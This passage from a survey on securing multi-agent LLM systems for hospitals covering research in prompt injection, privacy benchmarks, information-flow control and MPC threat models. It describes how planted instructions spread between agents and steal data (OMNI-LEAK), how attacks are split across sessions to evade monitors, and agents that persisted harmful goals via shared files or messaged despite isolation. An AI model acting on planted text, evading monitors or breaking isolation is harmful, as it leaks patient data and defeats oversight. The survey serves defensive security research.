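A second experiment placed 10 to 50 GPT-4o agents in a simulated town, where they talked in random pairs, with one agent infected at the start. Before speaking, each agent retrieved the three memories that scored highest for importance, relevance and recency. A model rated each memory's importance from 1 to 10. The infectious text normally scored 1.94 for importance, so agents stopped retrieving it and it died out after three turns. When Lee and Tiwari added a sentence telling the rating model to give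 it a 10, it scored 10 and reached every agent, in 4.7 turns on average with 10 agents and about 10.7 with 50.

The number of conversations per turn was the same in both cases, but the added sentence kept the text in use for longer, so each infected agent had time to reach more others. In the simple model, k therefore depends on how long an agent stays infected and how many others it can contact. The spread slowed towards the end because infected agents met more agents that were already infected, an effect the simple model ignores. The agents ran on old models, and the townspeople had no real task that might have kept them from repeating the text.

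### An instruction that changes form on the way

Self-copying text has to survive intact, which gives a filter something to look for. Naik, Culligan and colleagues (2026), in *OMNI-LEAK*, found that an instruction can spread without this. Their system has a coordinator, a database agent and an agent that sends emails. The attacker can't read the private table of employees' social security numbers, but can write in a public table, and plants an instruction in the field for a department's name. The attack then works as follows:

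1. A user who has access to both tables asks which department Mark works in.
2. The database agent reads the planted instruction and retrieves all the social security numbers.
3. It passes them to the coordinator, together with a request to send them to an outside address.
4. The coordinator has the email agent send them.

This is another case of a confused deputy, since the database agent was acting for a user who was allowed to see the numbers. Here, though, the misuse is spread over three agents.

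Naik and colleagues wrote ten attacks, each in one version for an attacker who knows the layout of the private table and one for an attacker who doesn't. They ran these with five ordinary questions and three sizes of database, ten times each, for 3,000 runs per model. The table gives the average number of questions needed for one successful theft, with ranges covering the three databases:

| Model used for all agents | Attacker knows the layout | Attacker does not |
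|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 4–6 | 7–9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9–17 | 14–20 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17–23 | 34–56 |
| o4-mini | 1 theft in 1,500 runs | None |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | None | None |

Hiding the layout offered little protection against the weaker models. Even a low rate of theft can matter in regular use. Naik and colleagues point out that at one theft per 500 questions, a company of 100 people could lose the data within five days. This assumes each person asks about one question a day that triggers the attack, which is a lot if only a few people are allowed to see the private table.

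Claude Sonnet 4 did not keep its perfect score in other set-ups. In a version without the email agent, the planted text was an instruction to copy the private numbers into the public table, and Claude Sonnet 4 did this about once in 78 questions on the smallest database. Naik and colleagues suspect that the model had learned in training to distrust unfamiliar email addresses, though they did not test this.

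Claude Sonnet 4 also failed when it depended on a weaker agent. When it coordinated agents running GPT-4.1 mini, thefts succeeded once in every 6 to 16 questions. GPT-4.1 mini had paraphrased the planted instruction in a way that hid its purpose, so the coordinator never received the wording that might have alerted it. With the roles reversed, four of six tests had no thefts, and the other two had one theft per 84 questions and one per 250. The three hospitals would therefore do better to use their most resistant model to read outside data than to coordinate.

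### Making an honest party receive private data

The attacker in OMNI-LEAK wants the stolen numbers. Laud and Pankova, in *Securing Multiparty Protocols against the Exposure of Data to Honest Parties*, consider an attacker whose only goal is for one honest party to learn another's data. Even if the attacker learns nothing, the receiving party has to clean its systems, and may have to scrub or destroy storage media, because the data could otherwise leak from there later.

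In one cited three-party protocol, one party can expose another's secret to a third. Suppose hospital A generates a key and sends it to hospital B, which uses it to encrypt a secret and sends the result to hospital C. C shouldn't be able to read the secret, but if A deliberately chooses a weak key, C can work it out. A never receives the encrypted message, so it doesn't learn the secret.

An ordinary security proof doesn't cover this attack because it deals only with what the corrupted parties learn. It assumes that an honest party like C will ignore anything it was not supposed to see. Counting C as corrupted along with A would be too strict, because a standard proof pools the knowledge of all corrupted parties. If every honest party were counted this way, secret sharing would be ruled out, since the three shares of a hospital's count reveal it when combined.

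Laud and Pankova's definition treats each honest party as a separate honest-but-curious adversary that doesn't pool its knowledge with anyone. A single attacker controls up to t other parties, which may deviate from the protocol. The protocol is secure if a simulator can reproduce what each party sees without using data that the party isn't entitled to. Ordinary security already guarantees this when the attacker follows the protocol, but it may not when the attacker stops early or cheats.

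Even a procedure for settling disputes can expose data. Suppose B sends C a private message and C falsely claims that it never arrived. Some protocols have B broadcast the message so that everyone can confirm it was sent, but this also reveals it to A. Laud and Pankova avoid this by having B and C agree on a random mask beforehand. B then broadcasts the masked message, and only C can remove the mask. To prevent other deviations, each party proves in zero knowledge in every round that it followed the protocol. The method requires a majority of parties to follow the protocol, so with three hospitals it tolerates one that cheats.

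The definition covers leaks that the protocol causes, but not an attacker who already has B's data and sends them to C. Among agents, that is the easier attack. A compromised agent at A can paste B's records into a message to C, and AgentLeak's scheduling agent did something similar without an attacker. C's staff would then have to search their agent's logs, memory, summaries and outgoing messages for the records. C could avoid much of this work by checking messages against a fixed form, as Maris does, before its agent reads or logs them.

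### What hospitals' agents share on purpose

Some systems are designed to pass on what agents have learned. *FedEHR-Agents* (Bai, Wang and Li, 2026) proposes one in which each hospital's agent writes programs that prepare patient records and train a model to predict outcomes such as death in hospital. After each round, the agent uploads its refined prompts and some modelling evidence, such as the measurements it selected, their importance and its model's test results. A server combines these into a general prompt and sends it to all the hospitals to guide the next round. Patient records and the agent's memory, which includes its programs and execution logs, stay at each hospital.

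Keeping the memory local blocks an obvious route for private data to leak. But the prompts are instructions that other hospitals' agents are supposed to follow. Suppose B's prompt recommends discarding patients with missing liver tests, and the server passes this rule on. The agents at A and C would drop those patients too, which could hide a drug reaction if doctors often skip the test in patients who have the reaction. Their programs would still run without errors. Because the server has a direct link to every hospital, a bad rule can reach them all in one round.

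The server uses the modelling evidence to decide which experience is reliable. This check should filter out many honest mistakes, but it is weaker against a dishonest hospital, because the hospital that writes the prompt also supplies the evidence for it. The prompt might also leak private data, for instance if an agent that has learned from only 45 cases mentions an unusual patient.

*Typed Federated Artifacts for the Agentic Web* (Chakraborty, Trieu and Gupta, 2026) describes SYNAPSE, a system that replaces free-form prompts with records that have fixed fields. It was built for a different purpose, sharing experience about which software tools an agent should use. Each record contains usage statistics, situations in which a tool worked, warnings about when not to use it, and templates for calling it. Before merging the records, the system rejects any that refer to an unknown tool or contain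 a number outside the permitted range.

It then merges similar entries by majority but keeps the dissenting ones in a conflict log, which agents see as warnings. If two hospitals recommended a tool and the third had found that it miscounts children, agents would still see the third hospital's objection.

Chakraborty and colleagues tested this on 258 requests with 3,180 tools, adding contradictory advice to as many as 60% of the contributions. With typed records, the model chose the right tool 58.3% of the time without contradictions and 57.5% of the time at the 60% level. With the same content as one block of text, the figures were 49.7% and 50.1%. Typed records therefore helped the model choose the right tool, but the text version was no more sensitive to contradictions. Discarding the dissenting entries made no measurable difference, and Chakraborty and colleagues do not claim that the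 log improves accuracy.

As a barrier to contamination, the format has the same weakness as Maris's message forms. Code can check the numbers and tool names, but not whether a warning about a real tool is true. The conflict log may even help a dishonest participant, because a warning that loses the vote still reaches the other agents. SYNAPSE's threat model assumes an honest-but-curious aggregator, and all the experiments ran with the planned noise for the statistics switched off.

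### Contamination that outlasts a session

Starting a new session clears an agent's context, but *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) lists many other places where contamination can survive, including the agent's memory, shared files, database rows, queues of scheduled jobs, and settings that the next agent reads. Most of these hold a value with no record of the prompt or source that led to it.

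Summaries make the origin even harder to trace. In one of Azarafrooz's examples, a secret from a configuration file enters the system in one session. A second session summarises it in a weekly digest, and a third attaches the digest to a status update that leaves the organisation. By then, nothing marks the text as coming from a protected source. A patient's record could leave hospital A in the same way, with each agent doing a reasonable task.

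Instructions can persist too. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) reports an experiment by Das and colleagues with agents given harmful goals. The agents could save these goals for a later agent to pursue, even one running a different model. When the researchers switched off the memory function, some agents used shared files instead.

Giving each user a separate memory prevents contamination through shared memory, but the agent can still send what it remembers to an outside tool. In *Isolated but Exposed* (2026), an attack of this kind extracted 80% of the private memory records when it could trigger the agent without limit, and 47% with only 20 triggers. Isolation between agents can also fail. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had exchanged messages and files during the July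 break-in at Hugging Face.

A monitor that examines one session at a time can miss an attack spread over several. Azarafrooz compared such a monitor with one that received every incoming message from all the sessions at once. Both monitors' detection rates fell by about half when the attacks were rewritten so that no single session looked suspicious. The full log fitted easily into the model's context, so lack of space did not cause the drop. The detection rate fell less for a monitor that kept only the 50 most suspicious fragments. The test used two sets of 54 scenarios, only Claude models, and unrefined prompts. Azarafrooz also warns that messages that look harmless can combine into an instruction to the monitor that reads them together.

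Deleting the original entry doesn't remove errors that have already spread from it. If C corrects its count from 800 to 80, the total of 965 may remain in a summary at A and in a plan that B's agent made from that summary. The hospitals can find these copies reliably only if every stored entry lists the entries it was based on. They also need to keep that list when an agent rewrites the text, and they can't rely on the agent to do this, because a misled agent may leave out the source that misled it.

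## What can prompt-level defences cover?

The cheapest way to protect an agent is to work on text, either by telling the model what to keep secret or by checking what it reads and writes. These prompt-level defences need no new protocol, database or hardware. There are five main kinds:

| Defence | What it acts on | Example at hospital A |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy instruction | The standing instructions the model reads before each task | "Never tell another hospital our case count" |
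| Marking untrusted text | The way the prompt presents outside text | Markers around C's notes show that they are data |
| Input or output filter | Text on its way into or out of the model | A classifier removes suspicious sentences from C's notes |
| Safety training | The model's weights | The developer trains the model to rank its owner's instructions above text in files |
| Second model as judge | A proposed message or action, or the first model's reasoning | Another model checks whether a reply tells B more than B needs |

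A model may ignore an instruction, a marker or its training, and a filter or judge may misread the text it checks. All five defences therefore make failures less likely but do not rule them out. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an association of AI developers, calls classifiers probabilistic controls for this reason. It contrasts them with deterministic controls, such as cutting off an agent's network access, and advises against relying on detection alone.

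### A perfect filter in the wrong place

Even if these defences made no mistakes about the text they process, they would miss several of the threats to the three hospitals.

Suppose hospital A hosts the agent and A's administrators want B's notes. The instructions, the filter and the judge are files and programs on A's machines, so the administrators can delete or bypass them. Safety training is part of the model's weights, but A can install a different model. Tests of these defences usually exclude such a host. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026), for example, assumes that nobody tampers with the model, the defence or the software that runs the agent.

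If B enters a false count, a filter that looks for instructions won't detect it, because the message has a number in the expected place and contains no instruction. A judge could question the count only if it is implausible.

Answers that are harmless individually can also reveal sensitive information when combined, as the totals 245 and 244 did. A filter that checks each message separately would correctly pass both. A judge with access to the whole history could catch some combinations, but only if it classified them as sensitive.

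A more accurate filter would not help in any of these cases, because the evidence of the attack isn't in the message it checks.

### What privacy instructions achieve

Instructions are more useful when the host is honest, the data are true and the agent has to decide what to share. Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues (2026) tested this in *PiSAs* with 265 invented workplace scenarios in which several coworkers share a system of agents and nobody attacks it. They labelled each fact by whether the task required it and who was allowed to see it. For example, an agent scheduling a meeting needs to know that an employee is busy from 10 to 11, but not that she has a medical appointment.

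They compared three designs. In one, a single agent saw everything. In the other two, each user had a separate agent, and the agents communicated either through a coordinator or directly. The table averages the results for eight models, all of which received the strongest of three levels of privacy instruction:

| Design | Unneeded facts leaked | Restricted facts that reached the wrong user | Needed facts gathered | Correct decisions |
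|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 36.8% | 100% (by definition) | 96.0% | 71.9% |
| Agents with a coordinator | 26.4% | 15.3% | 70.0% | 48.9% |
| Agents talking directly | 19.0% | 16.3% | 56.9% | 53.4% |

Separating the data reduced leaks, but this was partly because the agents shared less overall, including less of what the task required. With every model and design, at least 79.6% of runs leaked something or missed a needed fact.

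This standard is strict because one slip fails a run. The leak rates in the table also count a fact as leaked if it appeared in any of three runs, so the rates for a single run would be lower. The labels are open to dispute. Human annotators agreed with the benchmark on what the task required in 86.5% of cases, and on who could see a fact in 80.6%.

Gupta and colleagues also varied the strength of the privacy instruction, using GPT-5.6 Sol in the design where agents talk directly. Depending on the instruction's strength, between 14.9% and 28.0% of restricted facts reached the wrong user. When the agents also had private and shared memories, between 35.6% and 50.0% did. The memories helped the agents gather more of the facts they needed. For a hospital, whether agents share a memory may therefore matter more than how the privacy instruction is worded.

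As a single agent, GPT-5.6 Sol leaked only 0.2% of the facts that had nothing to do with the task. But it leaked 35.7% of the private details attached to useful facts, such as the reason for an absence, and 42.9% of the facts that looked relevant but should not have affected the decision. Much of a patient's record looks relevant to a drug reaction, so hospital agents would probably face these harder cases most of the time.

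Two filters that check or clean the agent's output reduced leakage further, cutting the share of unneeded facts leaked from 24.8% to about 6%. However, the share of needed facts gathered also fell, from 97.0% to 74.6% with one filter and 77.9% with the other. A small model trained to respect privacy leaked 76.2% of unneeded facts, far more than the general-purpose models.

### When each agent has a different owner

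Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *PAC-BENCH*, studied a situation closer to that of the hospitals. Two agents with different owners had to produce something together, such as a schedule, while each kept certain information secret. The main test used 100 scenarios and four models in every pairing. The table gives the results by the model that started the conversation, averaged over its four partners:

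| Model that started | Task completed | Privacy kept | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 71.3% | 74.0% | 54.3% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 41.3% | 71.0% | 30.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 33.3% | 67.5% | 19.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 46.3% | 69.5% | 18.5% |

Park and colleagues' figures only partly support their conclusion that privacy constraints substantially degrade collaboration. The average share of requirements met was 3 to 8 percentage points lower under these constraints than when agents could share everything, but the share of tasks fully completed rose for Llama and Qwen. The agents had more trouble both completing the task and keeping the secret in the same run.

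The results also contain at least one apparent error. For Qwen paired with GPT-5.1, the paper reports success rates of 64% on the task, 71% on privacy and 30% on both. The first two rates imply that at least 35% of runs succeed at both, unless the paper counts privacy differently for the combined rate.

Removing the privacy instruction reduced the share of runs that kept all secrets by 14.3 percentage points. Telling the agents to reason step by step about privacy didn't help; the share fell by 1.2 points. A plain instruction is therefore worth including, but elaborating on it may add little.

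Instructions can also damage correctness. In a sample of failed tasks, Park and colleagues attributed 41% of the failures to agents that made up details they were not allowed to disclose. If hospital B tells its agent to keep the count of 45 secret, the agent might give A a false number even though everyone at B is honest.

The agents had particular trouble protecting exact values. On a scale from 0 to 1, their privacy scores were 0.25–0.37 when they had to disguise a specific value and 0.58–0.69 when they had to withhold a particular part of the data. B's count is an exact value, so B would do better to enter it directly into an MPC program than to have an agent discuss it.

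### Attackers who adapt

Developers often test defences against prompt injection with a fixed set of planted texts, but a real attacker can change a text that fails. Ma and colleagues therefore tested ten defences against an automated attacker that revised its text based on which earlier attempts had worked. The attacker had no access to the model's internals and no information about which defence was in use.

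The fixed tests often made the defences look stronger than they were. One filter blocked every fixed attack but let through 28.0% of the adapted ones when it protected GPT-4o-mini, an old and small model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, 4.6% got through. The filter also removed harmless text that the agents needed, and reduced the share of ordinary tasks they completed by a quarter to a half. Defences that limited what an agent could do generally held up better than those that tried to recognise malicious text.

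Filters did worst when users let outside text decide what the agent should do, for instance by asking it to complete everything on a list. A malicious entry can then look like any other entry. Hospital A's researcher can reduce this risk by naming the action and the recipient in the request.

Some of the team had helped develop three of the ten defences, including ROPE, which was among those that held up best. The team also reported weaknesses in the other two, which makes favouritism less of a concern, but a fully independent test would be better.

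People can be more inventive than automated attackers. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition organised with AI developers and the UK and US government AI institutes, in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to mislead 13 models. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent do something harmful and leave no sign of it in its final answer. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

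The participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger, so Dziemian and colleagues don't present these rates as real-world frequencies. But the rates are per attempt, and if each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance, an attacker who made 200 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The results also age quickly. The organisers have repeated the competition several times, most recently in August 2026, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026).

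### Guarantees and averages

*AgentCrypt* (Karthikeyan, Guo and colleagues, 2025) argues that success rates are the wrong measure in regulated fields such as medicine, because a single disclosure can break the law. It also notes that an agent that can read private data and send messages can leak that data by mistake, without any attacker. The paper therefore calls for a worst-case guarantee, which holds whatever the model writes.

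In one system, every cell in a database has a policy that states who may read it. A tool encrypts the cell for those people before the agent receives it. In one example, an agent should send Aron's salary to his manager, Alice, but confuses Aron with Aaron and retrieves Aaron's record instead. Alice receives an encrypted number that she cannot decrypt. The agent has failed at its task, but Aaron's salary remains secret.

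For calculations, a wrapper program tracks which cells the agent has used and encrypts the result so that only people allowed to read all of those cells can open it. Suppose Alice asks for her own salary if Charlie earns more than $100,000 and for Bob's otherwise. She is allowed to see both her own salary and Bob's, but she could work out from the one she received whether Charlie earns more than $100,000. Because the answer depends on Charlie's salary, which she isn't allowed to see, she can't open it.

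The three hospitals could not use this rule as it stands. Only A may read A's count, and likewise for B and C, so nobody could read the total. Karthikeyan and colleagues allow for such cases with pre-approved tools whose results have their own policies. The hospitals could approve a tool that adds the three counts and lets all of them read the sum.

In 914 test scenarios, the agents did the right thing 84% of the time, and the system protected the tagged data every time. The agents were right 94.5–98.6% of the time in the 576 scenarios with accidental errors, such as choosing the wrong database, and about 63% of the time in the 338 that the paper classes as attacks. The 100% privacy figure follows largely from the design, since recipients without the right key can't read the data. It depends on correct tags and an unaltered wrapper, and it doesn't cover what an authorised result reveals.

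One argument for prompt-level defences is that fewer leaks are better even without a guarantee. In PiSAs, the output filters would reduce leaked facts from about 250 to 60 in every 1,000. Such defences can also be used on ordinary, untagged text. Newer models often leak less, too. When agents talked directly to one another in PiSAs, Kimi K2.5 leaked 47.5% of unneeded facts and its successor, Kimi K3, leaked 19.7%. But GPT-6 Astra leaked slightly more than the older GPT-5.6 Sol in the same design (11.9% against 9.2%).

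Which argument is stronger depends on the threat. When leaks are accidental, a lower average leak rate means less harm. An attacker can keep trying until something works, so a low average gives much less protection. For patient records and other data known in advance to be sensitive, the hospitals have good reason to insist on a guarantee and use prompt-level defences for the rest.

### Information-flow control, step by step

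Information-flow control (IFC) offers a guarantee of this kind for agents that also read untrusted text. Each piece of data carries a label, and code outside the model uses the labels to decide where the data may go. In FIDES, a system that Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, developed at Microsoft, a label (i, S) has two parts. The integrity i is T for trusted data or U for untrusted data, and S is the set of people who may read the data. When the system combines two pieces of data, the result has the label

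(i₁, S₁) ⊔ (i₂, S₂) = (i₁ ⊔ i₂, S₁ ∩ S₂).

Here i₁ ⊔ i₂ is U if either part is untrusted, and S₁ ∩ S₂ contains only those who may read both. If hospitals A and B may read one note and all three hospitals may read another, only A and B may read a summary of the two.

Suppose A's researcher asks her agent to compare a case note from B with a table from C and send the comparison to B. B's note has the label (U, {A, B}) and C's table has (U, {A, B, C}). FIDES could handle the request as follows:

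1. Ordinary code stores the note and the table in variables. The main model, which plans the work, sees only the variables' names, so nothing written in the files can influence it.
2. The main model plans from the researcher's request alone. It asks for a comparison and chooses B as the recipient.
3. A second model, which cannot use any tools, reads the files and writes the comparison. The result goes into a new variable with the label (U, {A, B}).
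4. Before sending it, ordinary code checks that the choice of action and recipient came from trusted text, and that everyone who will receive the message belongs to S. B does, so the message goes out.

If C's table contains a request to send B's note to an outside address, it may mislead the second model, but that model has no means of sending anything. If the researcher names C as the recipient by mistake, the check in step 4 blocks the message.

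Sometimes the main model's next step depends on what a file says. FIDES can then restrict the second model's answer to a fixed form, such as yes or no. Planted text might still cause a wrong answer, but a yes or no cannot contain a new instruction, so the policy can allow the main model to act on it.

CaMeL, an earlier system, has a model turn the user's request into a small program before the model reads any outside data. A special interpreter then runs the program. *SPA* (2026) explains that CaMeL tags each value with its source and permitted recipients, and applies a separate policy to each tool.

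### What the labels protect and what they cost

With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo, a widely used collection of prompt-injection tests. Its check doesn't depend on recognising malicious wording, so rewording an attack doesn't help the attacker unless the policy has a gap. Such gaps do occur. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which presents a formal language for programming agents with IFC, reports holes in CaMeL's defences and finds that some tasks are possible only with weaker controls.

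Costa and colleagues guarantee only that protected data will not flow directly to the wrong person. The agent's actions can still reveal that data indirectly. If A's agent writes to a liver specialist only when a patient has liver damage, anyone who sees that it sent the message learns the diagnosis, whatever the message contains. Preventing this would require blocking almost every visible action the agent takes after reading confidential data.

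Labels can show where data came from, but not whether they are true.

Lahjouji and Colaco find that, of the protections they survey, only IFC covers both leaks from combined data and inferences across a session. This is right as long as the labels stay in force. But labels that let A's researcher read two totals don't stop her from comparing them, so the hospitals would still need a privacy budget.

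IFC also makes agents less useful, because it blocks some legitimate actions. FIDES recovers some of this usefulness by hiding data in variables. With policy checks on, it completed 8% more tasks than a simpler agent under the same checks when both used GPT-4o, and 16% more with o1, a reasoning model. But the variables themselves also make the agent less useful, and with the checks off, FIDES completed 6.3% fewer tasks than the simpler agent. Ma and colleagues found CaMeL to be the most effective of their ten defences overall, but it also caused the largest drop in ordinary tasks completed on four of five models.

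The layout of a group of agents also matters. *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), an analysis that did not run any language models, found that dividing work among more agents reduced the spread of restrictive labels. However, the number of connections to monitor can grow with the square of the number of agents, from 3 pairs for three agents to 45 for ten. Giving sensitive tools to only a few agents reduced the loss of usefulness, so hospital A might let just one of its agents send messages to B and C.

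Like a privacy instruction, IFC depends on whoever runs the software. Costa and colleagues assume that the agent's configuration and models are trustworthy. If A hosts the agent, its administrators can relabel B's notes as readable by everyone or remove the check before sending. *Please Don't Kill My Vibe* (2025) proposes enforcing data-flow rules in the database instead of the agent. Hospital B could do this on its own machines and refuse to release a note that its rules protect. But once B has sent a note to A, the label works only if A's software enforces it. B would therefore need an attestation covering the labelling code and the policy as well as the model.

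## When is honest-but-curious good enough, and how is a fuller threat model written?

Every protection against malicious parties and compromised agents adds work, and some make the analysis slower or less useful. Organisations may reasonably omit some protections if they all want a correct result, have signed contracts, and would lose more by being caught than they could gain by cheating. Two well-documented public studies relied on roughly these conditions.

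### Pay in Boston

In 2015 and 2016, the Boston Women's Workforce Council studied gender and ethnicity pay gaps using data from 40–70 employers. Each employer added up its staff's earnings by gender and job category, and the Council was to see only the totals for all employers. *Secure MPC for Analytics as a Web Application* (Lapets, Volgushev and colleagues) describes the protocol. In the hospital example, each hospital would add a random mask to its count and send the result to a service provider, along with an encrypted copy of the mask that only the analyst can read. If the masks are 600, 310 and 250, the provider receives 720, 355 and 330, and adds them up to 1,405. The analyst subtracts the sum of the masks, 1,160, and gets the hospitals' total, 245.

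Lapets and colleagues assumed that the parties were honest-but-curious and that the provider and analyst, who together could unmask every employer's figures, did not collude. They argued that the Council wanted the study to succeed, that Boston University depended on its reputation for integrity, and that either would face legal liability if it obtained an employer's data.

This is convincing for the Council and the university, but it doesn't cover the employers, which could have entered false earnings. They had little reason to, since nobody would publish their individual figures. A dishonest provider could have changed the total by adding a number to the masked sum. It could also have altered the web page that applied the masks in the employers' browsers. The code was open source, but employers would have had to check that their browsers were running the published version.

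The Council still collects payroll data. Wojtanik (2023), in *The Boston Women's Workforce Council Finds a 30% Decline*, reports that the gender pay gap in Greater Boston had fallen from 30 to 21 cents. According to Boston University's *BU Data Platform Will Help Massachusetts*, companies can now also use the technology to comply with a state law on wage data. A company that volunteers probably wants the study to succeed, but one that takes part because the law requires it may not care. The Boston work prompted *Understanding Information Disclosure from Secure Computation Output* (2022), which points out that standard threat models don't cover what the published result reveals.

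### Students and taxes in Estonia

Estonian universities suspected that many computing students dropped out because companies hired them too early. Testing this required linking education records with tax records, which the tax office could not simply hand over. *Students and Taxes* (Bogdanov, Kamm and colleagues, 2016) describes how this was done with MPC on about 10.5 million tax records and 620,000 education records.

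The two data owners split their records into secret shares and sent them to three hosts: a state information systems authority, the finance ministry's IT centre, and Cybernetica, the company that supplied the software. The protocol was secure only against honest-but-curious hosts, so the hosts signed a contract not to collude or reveal personal data. The ministry's IT centre also reviewed the source code, but it lacked the expertise to judge the cryptography and relied on peer review by other researchers.

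Two details weakened the separation between the parties. The education ministry sent the students' ID numbers directly to the tax office, outside the MPC system, under a separate contract. After the first installation, Cybernetica supplied the compiled software to everyone involved, so a dishonest employee or an intruder there might have been able to alter the program on all three hosts.

The problems Bogdanov and colleagues report were mistakes. The software initially counted most students as having no income because of how it handled missing values. Correcting this took about six days of computing, and then the analyst accidentally used the old script, which added more than eight days. An honest-but-curious proof offers no protection against such errors. It also gives the parties no way to notice deliberate cheating, so the absence of reported cheating is weak evidence that none occurred.

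Still, the realistic alternative was weaker. Under the tax office's usual procedure, statisticians receive incomes only for groups of at least three people. When they repeated the study this way, they lost 10–30% of the sample, depending on the demographic group. Honest-but-curious MPC offered better privacy and more complete data. The data protection authority concluded that the hosts were not processing personal data.

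### What stronger security costs

Some of the extra work in Aumann and Lindell's protocol for covert parties comes from preparing and checking additional copies of the calculation. In the basic two-party method, one party sends the other an encrypted version of the whole calculation, called a garbled circuit. A dishonest sender could send a circuit that calculates something else. In Aumann and Lindell's protocol, the sender therefore prepares two circuits, and the receiver picks one at random to open and check, then uses the other. If one of the two is false, the receiver finds it half the time, so the deterrence factor ε is 0.5. With ten circuits, of which the receiver opens nine, ε is 0.9.

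Under the weakest of their definitions, the two-circuit version takes twice the work and bandwidth of the honest-but-curious protocol, a figure that comes from analysing the protocol. A later protocol, presented in *Covert Security with Public Verifiability*, takes only 20–40% more than the best honest-but-curious protocols at the same ε.

In the Estonian study, preparing the data took 385 hours, or 16 days. An extra 20–40% would have made that 19–22 days, and doubling it would have made it 32. These figures are only illustrative, because the study used a different kind of protocol with three hosts. Full malicious security usually adds more overhead. *Covert Adaptive Adversary Model* describes covert protocols as significantly more efficient than those for malicious parties, but the difference depends on the task and the protocol. The "orders of magnitude" that Khambhati and colleagues mention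 is the gap between MPC and ordinary computation, not between honest-but-curious and malicious security.

Computing time is hardly a reason to accept weaker security when summing three numbers, and performance was not a problem in Boston either. Explaining the system was harder. Lapets and colleagues say their protocol's simplicity gave decision-makers confidence that they understood its risks. In Estonia, explaining MPC to the lawyers and technical staff took several months. A more complicated protocol may meet more resistance, even if it runs fast enough.

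### When a penalty deters cheating

Suppose a hospital could gain 100,000 by cheating, has a 0.5 chance of being caught, and would then pay a penalty of 1,000,000. If it keeps the gain either way, the expected result is

100,000 − 0.5 × 1,000,000 = −400,000.

If the cheater also loses the gain when caught, the expected result is −450,000, so cheating is unprofitable in either case. In general, when the cheater keeps a gain G even if caught and pays a penalty P with probability q, cheating is profitable only if q is less than G/P, which is 10% here.

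The probability q combines the chance of detection with the chance that the cheat will pay. With an honest-but-curious protocol, detection depends on audits. If auditors check one run in 20 and always recognise cheating in the runs they check, q is 0.05 and the cheat can expect to gain 50,000. To remove that gain, the auditors would have to check more than one run in ten and compare the counts with patient records.

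If a protocol that detects cheating is also publicly verifiable, an honest party that catches a cheat receives a certificate that outsiders can check. Hospital B could then prove its case to a court. Faust, Hazay and colleagues (2021), in *Financially Backed Covert Security*, consider covert security well suited to parties that know one another's identities and care about their reputation. Hospitals clearly fit this description. For parties that don't, such as anonymous participants on the internet, the paper adds a financial penalty.

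Deterrence still leaves some risk, because a party may decide to cheat anyway, and a fine cannot make a leaked patient record secret again.

Honest-but-curious security could be good enough for the plain count, because the hospitals know one another, fixed programs exchange the shares, and audits can catch a false number. The case for it is much weaker if the hospitals use agents that read one another's text.

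### Why the penalty misses a compromised agent's attacker

Suppose an outsider plants text that makes B's agent cheat. The outsider gets the 100,000, and B pays the 1,000,000 if the others detect the cheating. A larger penalty would not deter the outsider, who doesn't pay it. A protocol that identifies the cheating party would correctly name B, whose agent did deviate, but it would not find the attacker. Someone who wanted to harm B might even attack its agent to get B fined.

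The penalty does give B a reason to protect its agent. If B expects a 10% chance each year that somebody will misuse the agent, and a 50% chance that the others would detect it, B's expected penalty is 50,000 a year. A measure that halves the chance of misuse is then worth up to 25,000 a year to B, before counting the harm to patients.

Dismissal and liability also cannot deter the agent itself, whose identity may be temporary, as Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report that Australia's Gradient Institute wrote for the government. They conclude that a responsible party must be answerable for each agent.

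### Writing the hospitals' threat model

Suppose each hospital runs its own agent. The hospitals compute the total with MPC, and hospital A also hosts a model in a TEE that compares the three sets of case notes. A statement such as "the system is secure against malicious parties" would not say which parts of this it covers. The hospitals should first list what they want to protect:

- **Patient records and notes:** nobody at another hospital may read them, and the report must not identify a patient.
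- **The three counts:** each stays secret from the other hospitals and the coordinator, except for what the total reveals.
- **The total and the report:** both must be correct, and all three hospitals must receive the same versions.
- **The agents' permissions and passwords:** nobody may use them for another purpose.
- **The records of who sent what:** nobody may change or delete them unnoticed.

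The next list contains what the hospitals assume to be safe:

- Each hospital's own machines protect its own data.
- The processor works as its maker claims, and nobody attacks it physically.
- The program inside the TEE is the one that all three hospitals examined.
- Each signing key belongs to the hospital it names.
- Ordinary code correctly enforces the privacy budget, the message forms and the permissions.
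- At most one hospital is corrupted, and a hospital with a compromised agent counts as corrupted.

Agents that have read another hospital's text, A's administrators and the truth of the counts are deliberately left off this list. The assumption about physical attacks is the weakest while A owns the machine.

The lists also need a date, because the system they describe can change. *Seven Security Challenges in Cross-domain Multi-agent LLM Systems* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) observes that traditional threat modelling assumes a stable set of components, whereas agents from different organisations may form and dissolve groups during a task. If a fourth hospital joins or B replaces its model, the hospitals have to check every assumption again.

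### Each role in three conditions

The same role can cause different harm depending on whether it follows the rules, cheats deliberately, or has come under somebody else's control:

| Role | Curious | Malicious | Compromised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data holder (B) | Subtracts its count from the total | Enters 450 instead of 45 | An intruder changes B's records |
| Venue (A's machines) | An administrator reads stored notes | A replaces the model | An outsider uses an administrator's password |
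| Coordinator | Keeps the answers it receives | Falsely reports that C has dropped out | Text in C's table changes its plan |
| Analyst | Compares the totals she has received | Asks questions chosen to isolate a patient | Somebody else uses her account |
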